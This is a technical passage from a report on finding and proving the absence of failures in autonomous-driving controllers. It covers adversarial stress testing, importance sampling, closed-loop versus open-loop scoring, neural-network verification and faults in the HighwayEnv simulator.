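One remedy is to learn other warning signs. *Safety and Reliability of DRL Agents Through Testing and Safety Monitoring* (Zolfagharian, 2024) presents STARLA, a search method that groups similar states and uses machine learning to predict which runs are likely to contain a fault. An evolutionary algorithm then combines and alters those runs. The paper tests STARLA on two simple control problems, balancing a pole and driving a car up a hill, so the results don't show how well it would work in traffic.

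### Adaptive stress testing

Adaptive stress testing, or AST, trains an adversary by reinforcement learning to cause the likeliest failure it can. At each step, the adversary chooses a disturbance $a_t$, such as an error in the perceived position of another car. Testers supply a probability distribution $f(a_t)$ for these disturbances. The adversary's total reward is:

$$R = \sum_t \log f(a_t) - \begin{cases} 0 & \text{if there is a collision} \\ \alpha + c\,d_{\text{closest}} & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

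The sum is higher for more likely disturbances. The constant $\alpha$ penalises a run without a collision, and the term with $c$ reduces that penalty as the vehicles get closer. Therefore, the adversary first learns to bring the vehicles together, then to cause a collision with smaller and more plausible errors.

In *Importance Sampling and PCA for Finding Failures in Commercial Autonomous Vehicles*, Warner, Eddy and colleagues (2026) tested this method on a commercial driverless-truck system. In their simulation, a car cuts in ahead of the truck while the adversary adds errors to the truck's estimate of the car's position. The typical error along the road is 1 m plus 2 per cent of the distance. The truck's planner uses rules and optimisation instead of a learned network, so the results are evidence about the search methods, not about learned controllers.

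Researchers compared AST with random sampling and with diffusion-based failure sampling (DiFS). DiFS trains a generative model on random error sequences, keeps the 30 per cent that bring the vehicles closest together, retrains the model on those and repeats.

| Method | Runs | Runs with a collision | Computing cost per collision | Average log-probability of the errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random sampling | 2,000 | 0% | – | – |
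| AST | 300 | 94.6% | $0.023 | –2,870 |
| DiFS | 300 | 3.1% | $0.518 | –1,491 |

The random runs found no failures, but this supports an upper bound of only 0.15 per cent on the failure rate. They took about 26 hours, and at that speed three million runs would take four and a half years on one machine. At the $1.20 an hour that Warner and colleagues paid, this would cost about $47,000. A company could afford that and use many machines at once to finish sooner, but it would have to pay again after each update and for each type of scenario.

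The 94.6 per cent is the adversary's success rate, not the truck's crash rate. AST's errors were much less likely than those from DiFS, although AST is supposed to look for likely failures. Warner and colleagues report that AST is prone to mode collapse, in which it keeps repeating one kind of failure. DiFS found fewer collisions, but they were more varied, and its errors were about as likely as ordinary random ones.

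### Importance sampling

Importance sampling can turn such a biased search into an estimate of the real failure rate. Let $f(x)$ be the probability of scenario $x$ in ordinary traffic and $g(x)$ its probability in the test. The tester draws $n$ scenarios from $g$ and calculates:

$$\hat p = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \mathbf{1}[x_i \text{ fails}]\,\frac{f(x_i)}{g(x_i)}$$

The indicator $\mathbf{1}$ is 1 for a failure and 0 otherwise. The ratio weights each scenario to correct for how much more often it occurs in the test than on the road. The estimate is correct on average if $g$ gives some probability to every failure that can happen under $f$. *Gradient-free Importance Sampling Scheme for Efficient Reliability Estimation* (2025) states this condition formally.

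Suppose the van moves aside dangerously late in one drive in a million, and the controller always crashes when it does. If the tester makes this happen in half of all trials, each crash gets a weight of $10^{-6}/0.5 = 2 \times 10^{-6}$. About 500 of 1,000 trials will end in a crash, which gives an estimated crash rate of one in a million, with an error of about 3 per cent. Ordinary sampling would need a billion trials for the same accuracy.

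Now suppose there is a second cause of crashes, sun glare that hides a braking car. It also occurs in one drive in a million, but the tester did not anticipate it and samples it only once in a billion trials. The 1,000 trials will almost certainly miss it, so the estimate will be half the true rate, while the calculated error remains 3 per cent. If glare does appear once, its weight is 1,000 and the estimated failure rate jumps to 100 per cent. The variance explains both results:

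$$\operatorname{Var}(\hat p) = \frac{1}{n}\left(\mathbb{E}_f\!\left[\mathbf{1}[x \text{ fails}]\,\frac{f(x)}{g(x)}\right] - p^2\right)$$

The number of trials needed becomes very large when the kinds of failures that happen on the road are much rarer in the test. In one example, an estimate with an error of 10 per cent would need 25 billion trials, compared with 50 million for ordinary sampling. *Rare Event Estimation via Iterative Unalignment* (2026), which applies importance sampling to language models, calls this problem under-coverage and says it can occur even when the test produces many more failures overall.

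If a few weights dominate the total, the estimate may be unreliable, but a cause of failure that never appeared in the trials has no weight to check. Testers can limit this problem by drawing a tenth of their scenarios from ordinary traffic, which keeps every weight at or below 10, although 1,000 trials would still miss the glare.

Long scenarios make the weights less stable because the weight of a sequence is the product of the ratios at every step. If each ratio is 1.1, the product after 100 steps is about 14,000. In 2023, Shuo Feng and others, then at the University of Michigan, published a method in *Nature* that concentrates on the few steps that are critical to safety. They removed the other states, connected the critical ones, and then trained simulated background drivers by reinforcement learning. According to Mcity, the university's vehicle-testing centre, this discards the long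 periods in which other road users behave as expected.

"Dense reinforcement learning for safety validation of autonomous vehicles" tested a real automated vehicle on highway and urban test tracks, using augmented reality to add simulated traffic. The simulated drivers made dangerous moves more often than real drivers do, and the results were weighted to correct for this. The paper reported that evaluation was 1,000 to 100,000 times faster than in ordinary traffic. With a speed-up of 1,000, a test that would otherwise need three million trials would need about 3,000. But the weights depend on a model of how often real drivers make each dangerous move. If that model makes hard cut-ins ten times too rare, the estimated rate of crashes they cause will be ten times too low.

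### Searches on learned controllers

Humeniuk and colleagues tested two highway controllers trained by reinforcement learning. Each controller shared a two-lane road with one other car in HighwayEnv, a simple two-dimensional simulator. The other car was a learned adversary that earned a large reward only for crashes the controller should have avoided. After 3,000 runs, a genetic algorithm replayed the adversary's successful actions in another 1,000 runs, with different starting positions, speeds and lanes.

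With the same number of runs, the combined search found 60 to 70 per cent more of these valid failures than the adversary alone. It produced about 200 distinct failures per controller, which the researchers grouped into about 12 patterns. In some patterns the controller changed lane into a car beside it, and in others it did not brake when the car ahead slowed down. The controllers received the other vehicles' true positions and speeds, so these failures were wrong actions, and the search could not have found a missed detection.

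Learned controllers can also fail differently from hand-written ones. *Evaluation as Evolution* (2026) ran an adversarial search against three controllers. A rule-based planner and a simple car-following model each crashed in 51.43 per cent of scenarios, and a partly learned controller crashed in 25.71 per cent. But the partly learned controller's crashes were far more severe, with an average relative speed of 19.7 m/s (71 km/h). That average may come from only nine crashes, because the percentages are consistent with as few as 35 scenarios. *Driving in Corner Case* (2025) reports that the end-to-end controllers UniAD and VAD performed notably worse in closed-loop tests when the surrounding cars behaved adversarially.

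Testers can find late or missed detections without simulating sensors by corrupting the list of vehicles that a controller receives. Nascimento, Shimanuki and colleagues (2025) did this in *Injecting Hallucinations in Autonomous Vehicles*, where a simulated vehicle had to cross a road through a stream of five cars travelling at up to 54 km/h. They ran 8,695 simulations with ordinary sensor errors and 9,661 with an additional fault.

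| Added fault | Odds of a collision, relative to no added fault |
|---|---|
| Missed detection of a car | 5.20 |
| Blind region to the left | 4.92 |
| Rotated positions | 2.52 |
| Car that does not exist | 2.23 |
| Delay of 0.29 or 0.58 s | 1.81 |
| Wrong distances | 1.46 (not statistically significant) |

The collision rate was about 1 per cent without an added fault and about 5 per cent with missed detections. The order of the faults depends partly on how severe and frequent the researchers made them. A delay of 0.58 s also matters less in this scenario than in the motorway event, because the vehicle can plan its crossing well in advance. The controller used a fixed rule to find a gap in traffic, so a learned controller might be more or less sensitive to each fault.

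Wrong distances significantly reduced the closest approach between vehicles but did not clearly increase collisions. A falsification search guided by closest approach might therefore use many runs on a fault that rarely causes a crash.

Some failures require both a perception error and unusual traffic. Warner and colleagues reused their adversary, without retraining, on cut-ins 5 m closer to the truck and 5 m further away. All 100 runs at each distance ended in a collision. *Collaborative Multi-Agent Testing for Emergent Failure Discovery in Autonomous Driving Systems* (2026) varies both traffic and perceived positions in a single search, but its controller is also rule-based.

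### Why open-loop scores can mislead

All these searches run in a closed loop. Open-loop scoring takes less compute and is more repeatable, but it puts the vehicle back on the recorded path at every frame. If a controller's heading is half a degree too far left at 30 m/s, the vehicle drifts 0.26 m sideways each second, so a three-second plan ends 0.8 m off. In a closed loop, if nothing corrects the error, the vehicle is 1.3 m off after five seconds and may be entering the next lane. *Post-Training in End-to-End Autonomous Driving* (2026) notes that open-loop tests cannot measure accumulating errors, interaction with other vehicles or the ability to recover.

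Open-loop scores can also penalise safe driving. If the human driver in a recording steered around a stationary car, a controller that stops behind it gets a large path error. Guan and colleagues list this among the structural reasons why open-loop and closed-loop scores disagree.

In *Do Open-Loop Metrics Predict Closed-Loop Driving?*, Wang, Jiang and colleagues (2026) compared published results for the same controllers on open-loop and closed-loop tests. Path error did not predict the closed-loop Driving Score on Bench2Drive. A rank correlation is 1 when two orderings are identical, –1 when one is the reverse of the other, and 0 when there is no correlation. Here it was –0.36 across seven controllers, which was not statistically significant.

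NAVSIM's total score did much better, with a correlation of 0.90 across eight controllers. It is still an open-loop score, but it combines collisions, staying on the road, time to collision, comfort and progress. The collision part on its own had a correlation of only 0.45, partly because all eight controllers scored between 97.8 and 99.5. Five of them show how the rankings differ:

| Controller | NAVSIM collision score | NAVSIM total | Bench2Drive Driving Score |
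|---|---|---|---|
| UniAD | 97.8 | 83.4 | 45.8 |
| Hydra-NeXt | 98.1 | 88.6 | 73.9 |
| SafeDrive | 99.5 | 91.6 | 66.8 |
| SparseDriveV2 | 98.5 | 92.0 | 89.2 |
| DriveSuprim | 98.6 | 93.5 | 83.0 |

SafeDrive had the best collision score but ranked fifth of eight in closed-loop testing. Wang and colleagues attribute this to penalties for slow driving. That explanation is doubtful because they also say that the protocol used for most of these results measures slow driving separately.

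The Driving Score is a poor measure of safety. It multiplies the share of the route completed by 0.60 for each collision with a vehicle and, under the stricter protocol, by 0.70 for each instance of driving too slowly. Under that protocol, a controller that finishes the route scores 60 if it hits one vehicle, but 49 if it drives too slowly twice. Scores can also vary by about 5 points between runs of the same controller. For the requirement in this report, the closed-loop collision rate for each scenario is more informative.

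Open-loop tests remain useful for early screening. In *DriveE2E* (2025), the controller with the highest open-loop path error also had the worst closed-loop results, although VAD had the lowest path error and UniAD the best closed-loop results. Wang and colleagues cite Waymo research in which open-loop error predicted closed-loop failures among controllers of the same design. Developers can therefore rely on open-loop error more when comparing versions of one controller than when comparing different designs.

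### Crashes that no driver could avoid

When a search rewards every collision, critics are right that an adversary can always cause a crash by swerving into the ego vehicle, and that such crashes provide no information about the controller. In the tests by Humeniuk and colleagues, an earlier adversary of this kind found fewer valid failures than a genetic algorithm that could not react to the controller.

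To address this, they discard a crash if the other car cut in or braked when it was already too close, or accelerated behind the ego vehicle in the same lane. The result depends on how they define "too close." They assume a reaction time of 0.2 s and a minimum gap of 5 m, which gives a safe distance of 10 m when both cars travel at 25 m/s and can brake equally hard. With the running example's reaction time of 0.5 s, the safe distance would be 17.5 m, and the vehicle would travel 12.5 m before it began to brake. Some of the crashes they count as valid failures may therefore be unavoidable for a real vehicle.

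A filter can also dismiss collisions that the controller could have prevented. Warner and colleagues classified four of the nine DiFS collisions as unavoidable because the truck would have had to brake at more than 7 m/s². At a closing speed of 10 m/s, the required braking exceeds that limit once the gap falls below about 7 m, even if the planner had plenty of time to brake earlier. A fairer test starts when the other car's manoeuvre first becomes visible and checks whether any permitted response from that moment would have prevented the crash.

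### What a count of failures measures

The number of failures a search finds also depends on how the search is set up. When Warner and colleagues changed only the adversary's learning rate, from 0.0003 to 0.001, the share of training runs with a collision fell from 96 to 3 per cent, even though the truck's software was the same. A low failure count may therefore mean that the controller is safe or that the adversary learned badly.

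Failure counts are more useful for comparing two versions of a controller when both get the same search budget and a newly trained adversary. An adversary trained on the old version may have learned to exploit only weaknesses that the update has fixed. Grouping similar failures also helps, but the number of groups depends on how the researchers define similarity. Humeniuk and colleagues tuned their grouping to match about 100 human-labelled scenarios.

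Neither counts nor groups give a failure rate. For that, testers need importance weights and a credible model of ordinary traffic.

### How much of the road the tests cover

Engineers have no agreed measure of scenario coverage. They can report what share of a catalogue of scenarios they tested, but the catalogue leaves out any scenario its compilers did not think of. The search by Humeniuk and colleagues involved only two vehicles, so it could not have produced the running example, which needs the van and the stationary car as well as the car being tested.

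Another measure is whether the tests include every combination of two values, such as each speed with each type of weather. With 11 quantities and ten values for each, a few hundred well-chosen runs can cover all the pairs, while testing every full combination would take 100 billion. But tests that cover every pair can still miss a combination of three conditions, which is what the Cruise collision with the bus required.

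Testers who sample failures at random can also estimate the probability that the next failure will be of a new kind. It is roughly the number of kinds seen exactly once, divided by the total number of failures. If 4 of 200 failures were the only ones of their kind, the probability is about 2 per cent. The estimate does not work for a guided search, which by design returns to failures it has already found. *Importance Sampling for Statistical Certification of Viable Initial Sets* (2026) notes that falsification usually covers only a limited part of the failure space, and instead tries to map the failing states within a chosen set of starting conditions. Its coverage figure applies only to that set, so engineers still have to justify excluding other starting conditions.

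## What can be proved when the controller is given the other cars' true positions?

Tests cover only the states that testers or a search program try. A verifier can check every state in a range, but the calculation is feasible only for small networks with few inputs. Researchers therefore often study controllers whose input is a short list of numbers giving the true positions and speeds of the nearby cars. If such a controller causes an avoidable collision, the mistake was in its choice of action, because it had accurate information about the other cars.

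### Bounding a network's outputs

Suppose a very small network decides whether to brake for the stationary car in the running example. At 30 m/s the ego vehicle needs 90 m to stop, so the network should choose braking at every gap up to 90 m. Its only input $x$ is the gap divided by 45 m, which runs from 0 to 2. Two hidden neurons replace negative values with zero, an operation known as ReLU. The output $y$ is the margin by which braking outscores not braking:

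$$h_1 = \max(0,\,x), \qquad h_2 = \max(0,\,x-1), \qquad y = 1.8 - h_1 + h_2$$

The network brakes whenever $y$ is positive. A verifier cannot try every value of $x$, so it calculates a range for each neuron. Here $h_1$ lies between 0 and 2, and $h_2$ between 0 and 1. The lowest output these ranges allow is $1.8 - 2 + 0 = -0.2$, so the verifier cannot rule out a failure to brake. The actual value of $y$ never falls below 0.8. The bound is loose because it combines $h_1 = 2$, which occurs only at a gap of 90 m, with $h_2 = 0$, which occurs only at 45 m or less.

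The verifier can tighten the bound by splitting the range of inputs. For gaps from 0 to 45 m, $h_2$ is always zero and the lowest output is 0.8. For gaps from 45 to 90 m, the bound is still –0.2, so the verifier splits that range again, and each half gives a lowest output of 0.3. Together, the three pieces prove that the network brakes at every gap from 0 to 90 m. With several inputs, the range becomes a box, and the number of pieces can grow quickly. Cutting each input's range into ten gives 100 boxes for two inputs and ten billion for ten inputs.

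Modern verifiers therefore try to tighten the bound before they split. They enclose each neuron's output between straight-line functions of the input instead of using a fixed range. In the example, $h_2$ is never less than $x - 1$. Substituting this line gives $y \geq 1.8 - x + (x - 1) = 0.8$ for the whole range, with no splitting. The choice of line matters, because $h_2 \geq 0$ is also true but gives a bound of –0.2 again.

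*The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)* (Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues, 2025) describes the tools in an annual contest for such verifiers. The winner, α,β-CROWN, adjusts the lines to tighten the bound and splits the problem where the result is still too loose. It can split on an input or on a neuron. To split on a neuron, it treats the case where the neuron outputs zero and the case where it does not as separate problems. A network with 32 hidden neurons has up to 4 billion combinations of such cases, and one with 512 has up to about $10^{154}$. Verification is possible because most neurons stay in one case throughout a small box.

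A verifier can prove the property, find a counterexample, or run out of time without an answer. Anyone can check a counterexample by running the network on that input, but a claimed proof is harder to check. So when tools disagree, the competition's organisers run the network on the claimed counterexample and accept it only if the output violates the property. Tools gain 10 points for a correct answer and lose 150 for a wrong one.

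### Following the vehicle through repeated decisions

A safe action at one instant does not show that the vehicle will stay safe, because each action changes the next input. Forward reachability extends the calculation over time. The verifier starts with a set of states, such as all gaps from 95 to 105 m and all speeds from 29 to 31 m/s. It bounds the accelerations the network could choose anywhere in that set, uses the equations of motion to bound where both cars could be at the next decision, and repeats the process from there. If $R_k$ is the set after $k$ decisions, the next set must satisfy:

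$$R_{k+1} \supseteq \{\, f(x, u, w) : x \in R_k,\; u \in N(R_k),\; w \in W \,\}$$

Here $f$ is the model of the cars' motion, $N(R_k)$ is the bound on the network's outputs over $R_k$, and $W$ contains everything the other car might do. The true reachable set consists of all states the system can reach from its starting states, and the verifier computes a larger set that is guaranteed to contain it. If the larger set never includes a collision, the vehicle is safe for the number of steps computed. A collision in the larger set may be real, or it may involve only states that the system can't reach.

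That added part can grow at every step. Suppose a controller corrects half of any error in its following distance each time it acts. An error of 1 m shrinks to 0.5 m, then 0.25 m, and after ten steps it is about 1 mm. A verifier that bounds the error and the correction separately finds an error of up to 1 m and a correction of up to 0.5 m, each in either direction. It then combines a positive error with a correction that the controller would make only for a negative one, so its bound grows to 1.5 m after one step and 58 m after ten.

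Tracking the line that relates the correction to the error removes the problem here. But a real network is not linear over a large set of states, so each step still adds some overestimation, and the next step has to bound the network over a larger set. Splitting the set can limit this growth, but the verifier then has more sets to track. Some of the growth is also real. If the car in front may either keep its speed or brake at 8 m/s², its possible positions spread over 4 m after one second and 16 m after two. A successful calculation over five seconds covers only those five seconds.

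In *Learning a Safety Verifiable Adaptive Cruise Controller from Human Driving Data*, Lin, Verwer and Dolan (2019) warned that chaining a neural network's steps together would produce large over-approximation errors and require a lot of computation. They instead used recordings of human drivers to learn a controller with a few driving modes, each with a linear formula for acceleration. The reachability tool SpaceEx could then bound the states the controlled car might reach while following a car that could do anything within set limits on its speed and braking.

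On its own, the learned controller could collide. With one of the formulas learned from human drivers, it would brake at less than 1.7 m/s² even in the worst case, although the vehicle could brake at 4 m/s². Lin and colleagues then added a rule that forces the vehicle to brake when it is less than, for example, two seconds from the position of the car in front, and proved that this version could not collide. But the highway scenario assumes that the car in front never drives slower than 22 m/s (79 km/h). The same rule would not prevent a collision with a stationary car, because a vehicle travelling at 33 m/s covers 66 m in two seconds but needs 136 m to stop at 4 m/s².

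### A condition that stays true

Proof by invariant avoids the growing error because the verifier does not have to follow the vehicle through time. The verifier needs a condition that rules out a collision, and a proof that any permitted decision keeps that condition true until the next decision. As with the RSS proof, the result covers a trip of any length.

Prebet, Teuber and Platzer (2025), in *Verification of Autonomous Neural Car Control with KeYmaera X*, applied this approach to the ABZ 2025 conference's highway case study, which came with a written specification, a set-up for the simulator HighwayEnv and trained controllers. For the proof, they modelled two cars of length $L$ in a single lane. The front car can change its acceleration at any time and brake at up to $B_{\max}$. The ego vehicle makes a new decision at least every $T$ seconds, and its brakes are guaranteed to deliver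 only $B_{\min}$, which may be weaker than $B_{\max}$.

Let $x_e$ and $x_f$ be the positions of the ego vehicle and the front car, and $v_e$ and $v_f$ their speeds. With both braking rates written as positive numbers, the ego vehicle can still avoid a collision by braking at once if:

$$x_f - x_e > L + \frac{v_e^2}{2B_{\min}} - \frac{v_f^2}{2B_{\max}}$$

Suppose the ego vehicle is travelling at 30 m/s, the front car at 20 m/s, and both brake at 5 m/s². The ego vehicle needs 90 m to stop and the front car 40 m, so the distance between their positions must exceed 50 m plus a car length.

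If the controller does anything other than brake, up to $T$ seconds may pass before it can correct its choice. Accelerating at a rate $a$ during that time increases the required distance by:

$$\left(1 + \frac{a}{B_{\min}}\right)\left(v_e T + \tfrac{1}{2} a T^2\right)$$

The second bracket is the distance the vehicle covers in $T$ seconds. Multiplying it by the first bracket adds the longer braking distance that results from the higher speed. For braking weaker than $B_{\min}$, $a$ is negative and the formula still applies, unless the vehicle would stop within $T$ seconds. In that case, the model uses the point where it would stop. With $T = 1$ s, the example gives:

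| Action for the next second | Distance the ego vehicle covers before stopping | Required distance, plus a car length |
|---|---|---|
| Brake at 5 m/s² | 90 m | 50 m |
| Coast | 120 m | 80 m |
| Accelerate at 5 m/s² | 155 m | 115 m |

The condition closely resembles the RSS following distance, but the required distance depends on the action the controller chooses instead of always allowing for full acceleration. Coasting is therefore acceptable at some distances where accelerating is not.

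To see how the condition stays true, suppose the cars are 85 m plus a car length apart and the ego vehicle coasts for a second. If the front car brakes at 5 m/s² during that second, the distance falls to 72.5 m plus a car length. The front car is now travelling at 15 m/s and needs 22.5 m to stop, so the ego vehicle needs 67.5 m if it starts braking. It still has the 5 m to spare that it had before it coasted. If the front car does not brake, the ego vehicle has even more room.

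The proof has to cover every instant between decisions as well as the decisions themselves. KeYmaera X, a theorem prover for systems that combine computer decisions with continuous motion, works directly with the equations for the cars' speed and acceleration. It completed the main proof in about 15 seconds and 21,000 steps. Prebet and colleagues left the braking rates, the speed limit and the reaction bound as symbols, so the proof applies to any values that meet the assumptions.

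They also proved a matching condition for when another car accelerates towards the ego vehicle from behind and the ego vehicle escapes by speeding up. Suppose the speed limit is 40 m/s, both cars can accelerate at 5 m/s², the ego vehicle is travelling at 20 m/s and the other car at 30 m/s. The other car gains 30 m before both reach the limit, so the ego vehicle must start more than 30 m plus a car length ahead.

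### From a safe rule to a particular network

A verifier must still show that a particular network obeys the rule. The networks that Prebet and colleagues studied score three actions: brake, idle (coast) and accelerate. The vehicle takes the highest-scoring one. The verifier searches the states that satisfy the invariant for one in which the network chooses a forbidden action. Behind another car, the rule always allows braking. In the example above, a network that idles at 70 m plus a car length breaks the rule because coasting requires 80 m.

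If no such state exists, the vehicle can never hit the car in front in the model, however long it drives. The verifier examines only single decisions, so its work does not increase with the length of the trip, and no error builds up between steps.

The requirement contains squared speeds, but most network verifiers accept only linear formulas. Prebet and colleagues therefore used NCubeV, a tool they had recently proposed that also handles polynomials. It can list every region of states in which the network violates the requirement, instead of stopping at the first counterexample.

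A counterexample here is an unsafe choice, which does not always lead to a crash. If the vehicle idles at 70 m and the front car keeps its speed, the controller can still brake a moment later. To find out which unsafe choices led to crashes, the researchers ran simulations from states in those regions.

### What the verifier found

The first network that Prebet and colleagues verified had two hidden layers of 256 neurons. According to their conference slides, it never crashed in 1,000 runs in the simulator's default traffic. NCubeV then took 3.6 hours to find 14,917 regions where the network made unsafe choices. Simulations started from those regions produced 538 crashes in default traffic, all of which the vehicle could have avoided by braking. When the front car made an emergency stop instead, the simulations produced 3,593 crashes.

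The researchers also ran 1,000 simulations in which the front car braked hard. Each began in a randomly chosen state that satisfied the invariant, so a controller that braked immediately would have avoided every collision. With the network in control, the ego vehicle crashed in 996 runs. The test also limited the ego vehicle's brakes to $B_{\min}$, although the network had learned to drive with full braking power. The 99.6 per cent crash rate is therefore the combined effect of the front car's harder braking and the ego vehicle's weaker brakes.

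The rule that NCubeV used to check the network can also check each action while the vehicle is driving. The researchers tried two methods for this. VeriPhy replaces a forbidden action with a fallback, in this case braking. Justified Speculative Control chooses the allowed action that the network scored highest. The reward in the table is the simulator's score for driving performance.

| | Default traffic: reward | Default traffic: crashes | Hard-braking front car: reward | Hard-braking front car: crashes |
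|---|---|---|---|---|
| Network alone | 17.63 | 0% | 5.44 | 99.6% |
| With VeriPhy | 16.72 | 0% | 16.47 | 0% |
| With Justified Speculative Control | 17.63 | 0% | 16.47 | 0% |

Both checks eliminated the crashes. In default traffic, Justified Speculative Control did not lower the average reward, while VeriPhy lowered it by about 5 per cent. Other researchers have used different rules to build shields for HighwayEnv.

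These results are good evidence for the rule, but the formal guarantee does not fully cover the programs the researchers ran. Justified Speculative Control normally intervenes only when traffic behaves as the model predicts. The researchers relaxed this requirement because HighwayEnv departed from the model so often that the protection would have been off in most states. They also ran VeriPhy as an ordinary Python program, without its usual verified code generation.

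### A better network that still failed

Prebet and colleagues then changed the training. They started 80 per cent of the runs in states that satisfied the invariant. In each control round, every other car had a 15 per cent chance of starting an emergency stop, so a given car had about an 80 per cent chance of doing so within ten rounds. The new network had only two layers of 16 neurons, to make verification easier, and they assumed that its brakes always delivered 5 m/s².

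This network had no crashes in 1,000 runs behind a hard-braking car, which supports a failure rate of no more than about 0.3 per cent. NCubeV took 1.9 hours to find 11,059 regions where the network's choice was unsafe. Simulations started from those regions produced 4,852 crashes in default traffic and 8,713 behind a hard-braking car.

| | Larger network | Smaller, retrained network |
|---|---|---|
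| Hidden neurons | 512 | 32 |
| Cars in the verified scenario | 2 | 2 to 5 |
| Crashes in 1,000 runs, default traffic | 0 | – |
| Crashes in 1,000 runs, hard-braking front car | 996 | 0 |
| Regions with an unsafe choice | 14,917 | 11,059 |
| Crashes found from those regions, default traffic | 538 | 4,852 |
| Crashes found from those regions, hard-braking front car | 3,593 | 8,713 |

The retrained network was much safer in the random runs, even though simulations from its counterexamples produced more crashes. These results are compatible because the verifier searches for states in which the network's choice is bad, however rare they are. The number of regions doesn't measure the failure rate either, because one large set of unsafe states may appear as one region or as hundreds, depending on how the verifier divides the inputs. The networks' requirements also differed, since the larger one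 had to handle only two cars.

To include more cars, the researchers assumed that each car further ahead was faster than the one behind it, which lets the car directly in front of the ego vehicle avoid crashing. If that car hit a stationary vehicle, it could stop far more abruptly than $B_{\max}$ allows, and even a verified network might not stop the ego vehicle in time.

### Faults in the simulator

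Prebet and colleagues attribute many of the unsafe choices to the networks' training conditions. HighwayEnv controls the other cars with the Intelligent Driver Model, a formula that traffic researchers developed to study congestion. Cars that follow it rarely brake hard, so a network trained among them has little chance to learn to leave room for an emergency stop. The simulator also always gave the ego vehicle full braking power, although the specification allows weaker brakes.

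The researchers believe that the default simulator also starts its runs from only a small part of the states the specification allows, because the verifier found many other starting states that led to crashes even in default traffic. This would explain why the larger network completed 1,000 default runs without a crash but crashed 538 times from the states NCubeV selected.

These explanations are plausible, and the retrained network's performance in random runs supports them. But the retraining changed the starting states, the traffic, the braking assumption and the network's size all at once, so it does not show how much each change contributed. Even after training in harder traffic, the network still had thousands of unsafe regions.

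Another fault affected the controllers supplied with the case study. The specification describes a "brake" action that slows the car. In the supplied set-up, the action instead lowered a target speed by 5 m/s, and a separate program adjusted the car's speed to match. A car travelling at 10 m/s with a target of 20 m/s would respond to "brake" by accelerating towards 15 m/s. The "faster" action could also slow the car, so a proof based on the written specification would not have applied to the supplied controllers. Prebet and colleagues corrected this setting before training their own two networks, so it did not cause the crashes in the table.

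Some crashes were artifacts of the simulator's time step. In 181 of the retrained network's crashes in default traffic and 40 of those behind a hard-braking car, the ego vehicle would have crashed even if it had braked, although the proof guaranteed that braking would be safe. HighwayEnv approximates continuous motion with Euler's method, which moves the cars in short steps. If it calculates each step from the speed at the start of that step, it slightly overestimates how far a braking car travels.

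At ten steps a second, a simulated car that brakes from 30 m/s travels 1.5 m too far before it stops, and one that brakes from 20 m/s travels 1 m too far. If the faster car is following the slower one and should stop less than 0.5 m behind it, the two will therefore collide in the simulation. At 100 steps a second, the 0.5 m difference falls to 5 cm. When the researchers used a finer step, the crashes that had occurred despite braking disappeared, but almost all the crashes caused by the network's choices remained.

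Prebet and colleagues conclude that the default HighwayEnv is not a reliable basis for training safe controllers. They treated their model as correct and the simulator as wrong, but acknowledge that this is not always justified. For the "brake" action, the written specification supported their choice. Without a specification, a disagreement between a proof and a simulation shows only that at least one of them is wrong.

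### How large a controller can be

Network verifiers can now handle many kinds of network. The VNN-COMP 2025 competition had 16 regular and 9 extended sets of problems, and Kaulen and colleagues report that α,β-CROWN accepts image-processing networks and transformers, the architecture behind language models. A verifier that accepts a type of network may still be unable to prove a driving requirement for a large network of that type. A typical competition problem is to determine whether small changes to one image can alter its classification, and each set of problems has a total time limit of six hours. *VNN-COMP'26 Call for Participation* (Wooding, 2026) announced another round for July 2026.

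VNN-COMP tests open-loop requirements, which concern a network's outputs for a given set of inputs. A category of a separate contest, ARCH-COMP, covers the closed-loop behaviour of network-controlled systems (Sasaki, 2026). An invariant connects the two by reducing a closed-loop requirement to a check of individual decisions.

In *Compositional code-level safety verification for automated driving controllers* (2025), Nenchev, Imrie and colleagues used the same reduction to check a controller's program code as well as its network. Their framework, CoCoSaFe, first computes the set of states from which some permitted acceleration can always keep the vehicle safe. It then checks whether a vehicle driven by the controller from any state in that set will still be in the set 0.2 s later. Earlier methods checked the code over many consecutive steps, and their running time generally grew exponentially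 with the number of steps.

CoCoSaFe handles following distance and steering separately. The proof for the cruise controller assumes that the road's curvature stays within limits, and the proof for the lane-keeping controller assumes that the speed does. A speed limit for bends links these two assumptions. With the tyre grip that Nenchev and colleagues assume, this limit is about 26 km/h on the tightest bend they consider. Because the proofs are separate, engineers can update one controller without repeating the whole proof for the other.

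Each of the four cruise controllers had to stay at least 5 m and 0.8 s behind the car in front, so a failure does not necessarily mean a collision. Only one controller passed. It plans by optimisation, using the same model of motion as the proof, and the check took 6.1 minutes. A version of the Intelligent Driver Model, a simple proportional controller and the only neural network all failed.

The network had a single hidden layer of 30 neurons and only 151 parameters, but a general-purpose program checker could not finish analysing it within an hour. Nenchev and colleagues therefore split the work between two tools. The program checker first checked the real network in two individual states, then checked the surrounding code with a three-neuron network in place of the real one. Marabou, a dedicated network verifier, found a counterexample in the real network in about a minute. The whole process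 took 21.4 minutes. In the counterexample, the ego vehicle was already close behind a braking car. The network braked at almost the available 4 m/s², but this was not enough to meet the requirement.

The controller that passed is proved safe only under the model's assumption that the car in front never brakes harder than 2 m/s². Suppose the ego vehicle is travelling at 30 m/s and the front car at 20 m/s, and the ego vehicle immediately brakes at 4 m/s². It needs a gap of 25 m to avoid a collision if the front car brakes at 2 m/s². If the front car brakes at 8 m/s², as it might in an ordinary emergency stop, the ego vehicle needs 87.5 m, and the proof does not cover this case.

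The larger network in the ABZ study had more than 65,000 weights between its two hidden layers, and NCubeV could list its counterexamples in a few hours. Camera-based controllers are much larger. The larger version of Reasoning-VLA, one of the controllers in the crash tests described earlier, has 7 billion parameters. Its input also consists of images, for which nobody can write down a simple condition such as a minimum distance. One tool in VNN-COMP 2025 offers a method that scales better to large networks and inputs, but Kaulen and colleagues note that it gives only a probabilistic guarantee.

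### What true positions leave out

Nenchev and colleagues assume perfect perception, in which the controller always has complete and accurate information. The network in the ABZ study also receives exact positions and speeds. The model also assumes that this information is current and that each decision takes effect immediately. $T$ limits the time between decisions, not the end-to-end latency. With the 430 ms delay calculated earlier and a closing speed of 10 m/s, the real gap is 4.3 m shorter than the one the controller uses. Engineers would have to include this delay in the model before relying on the proof.

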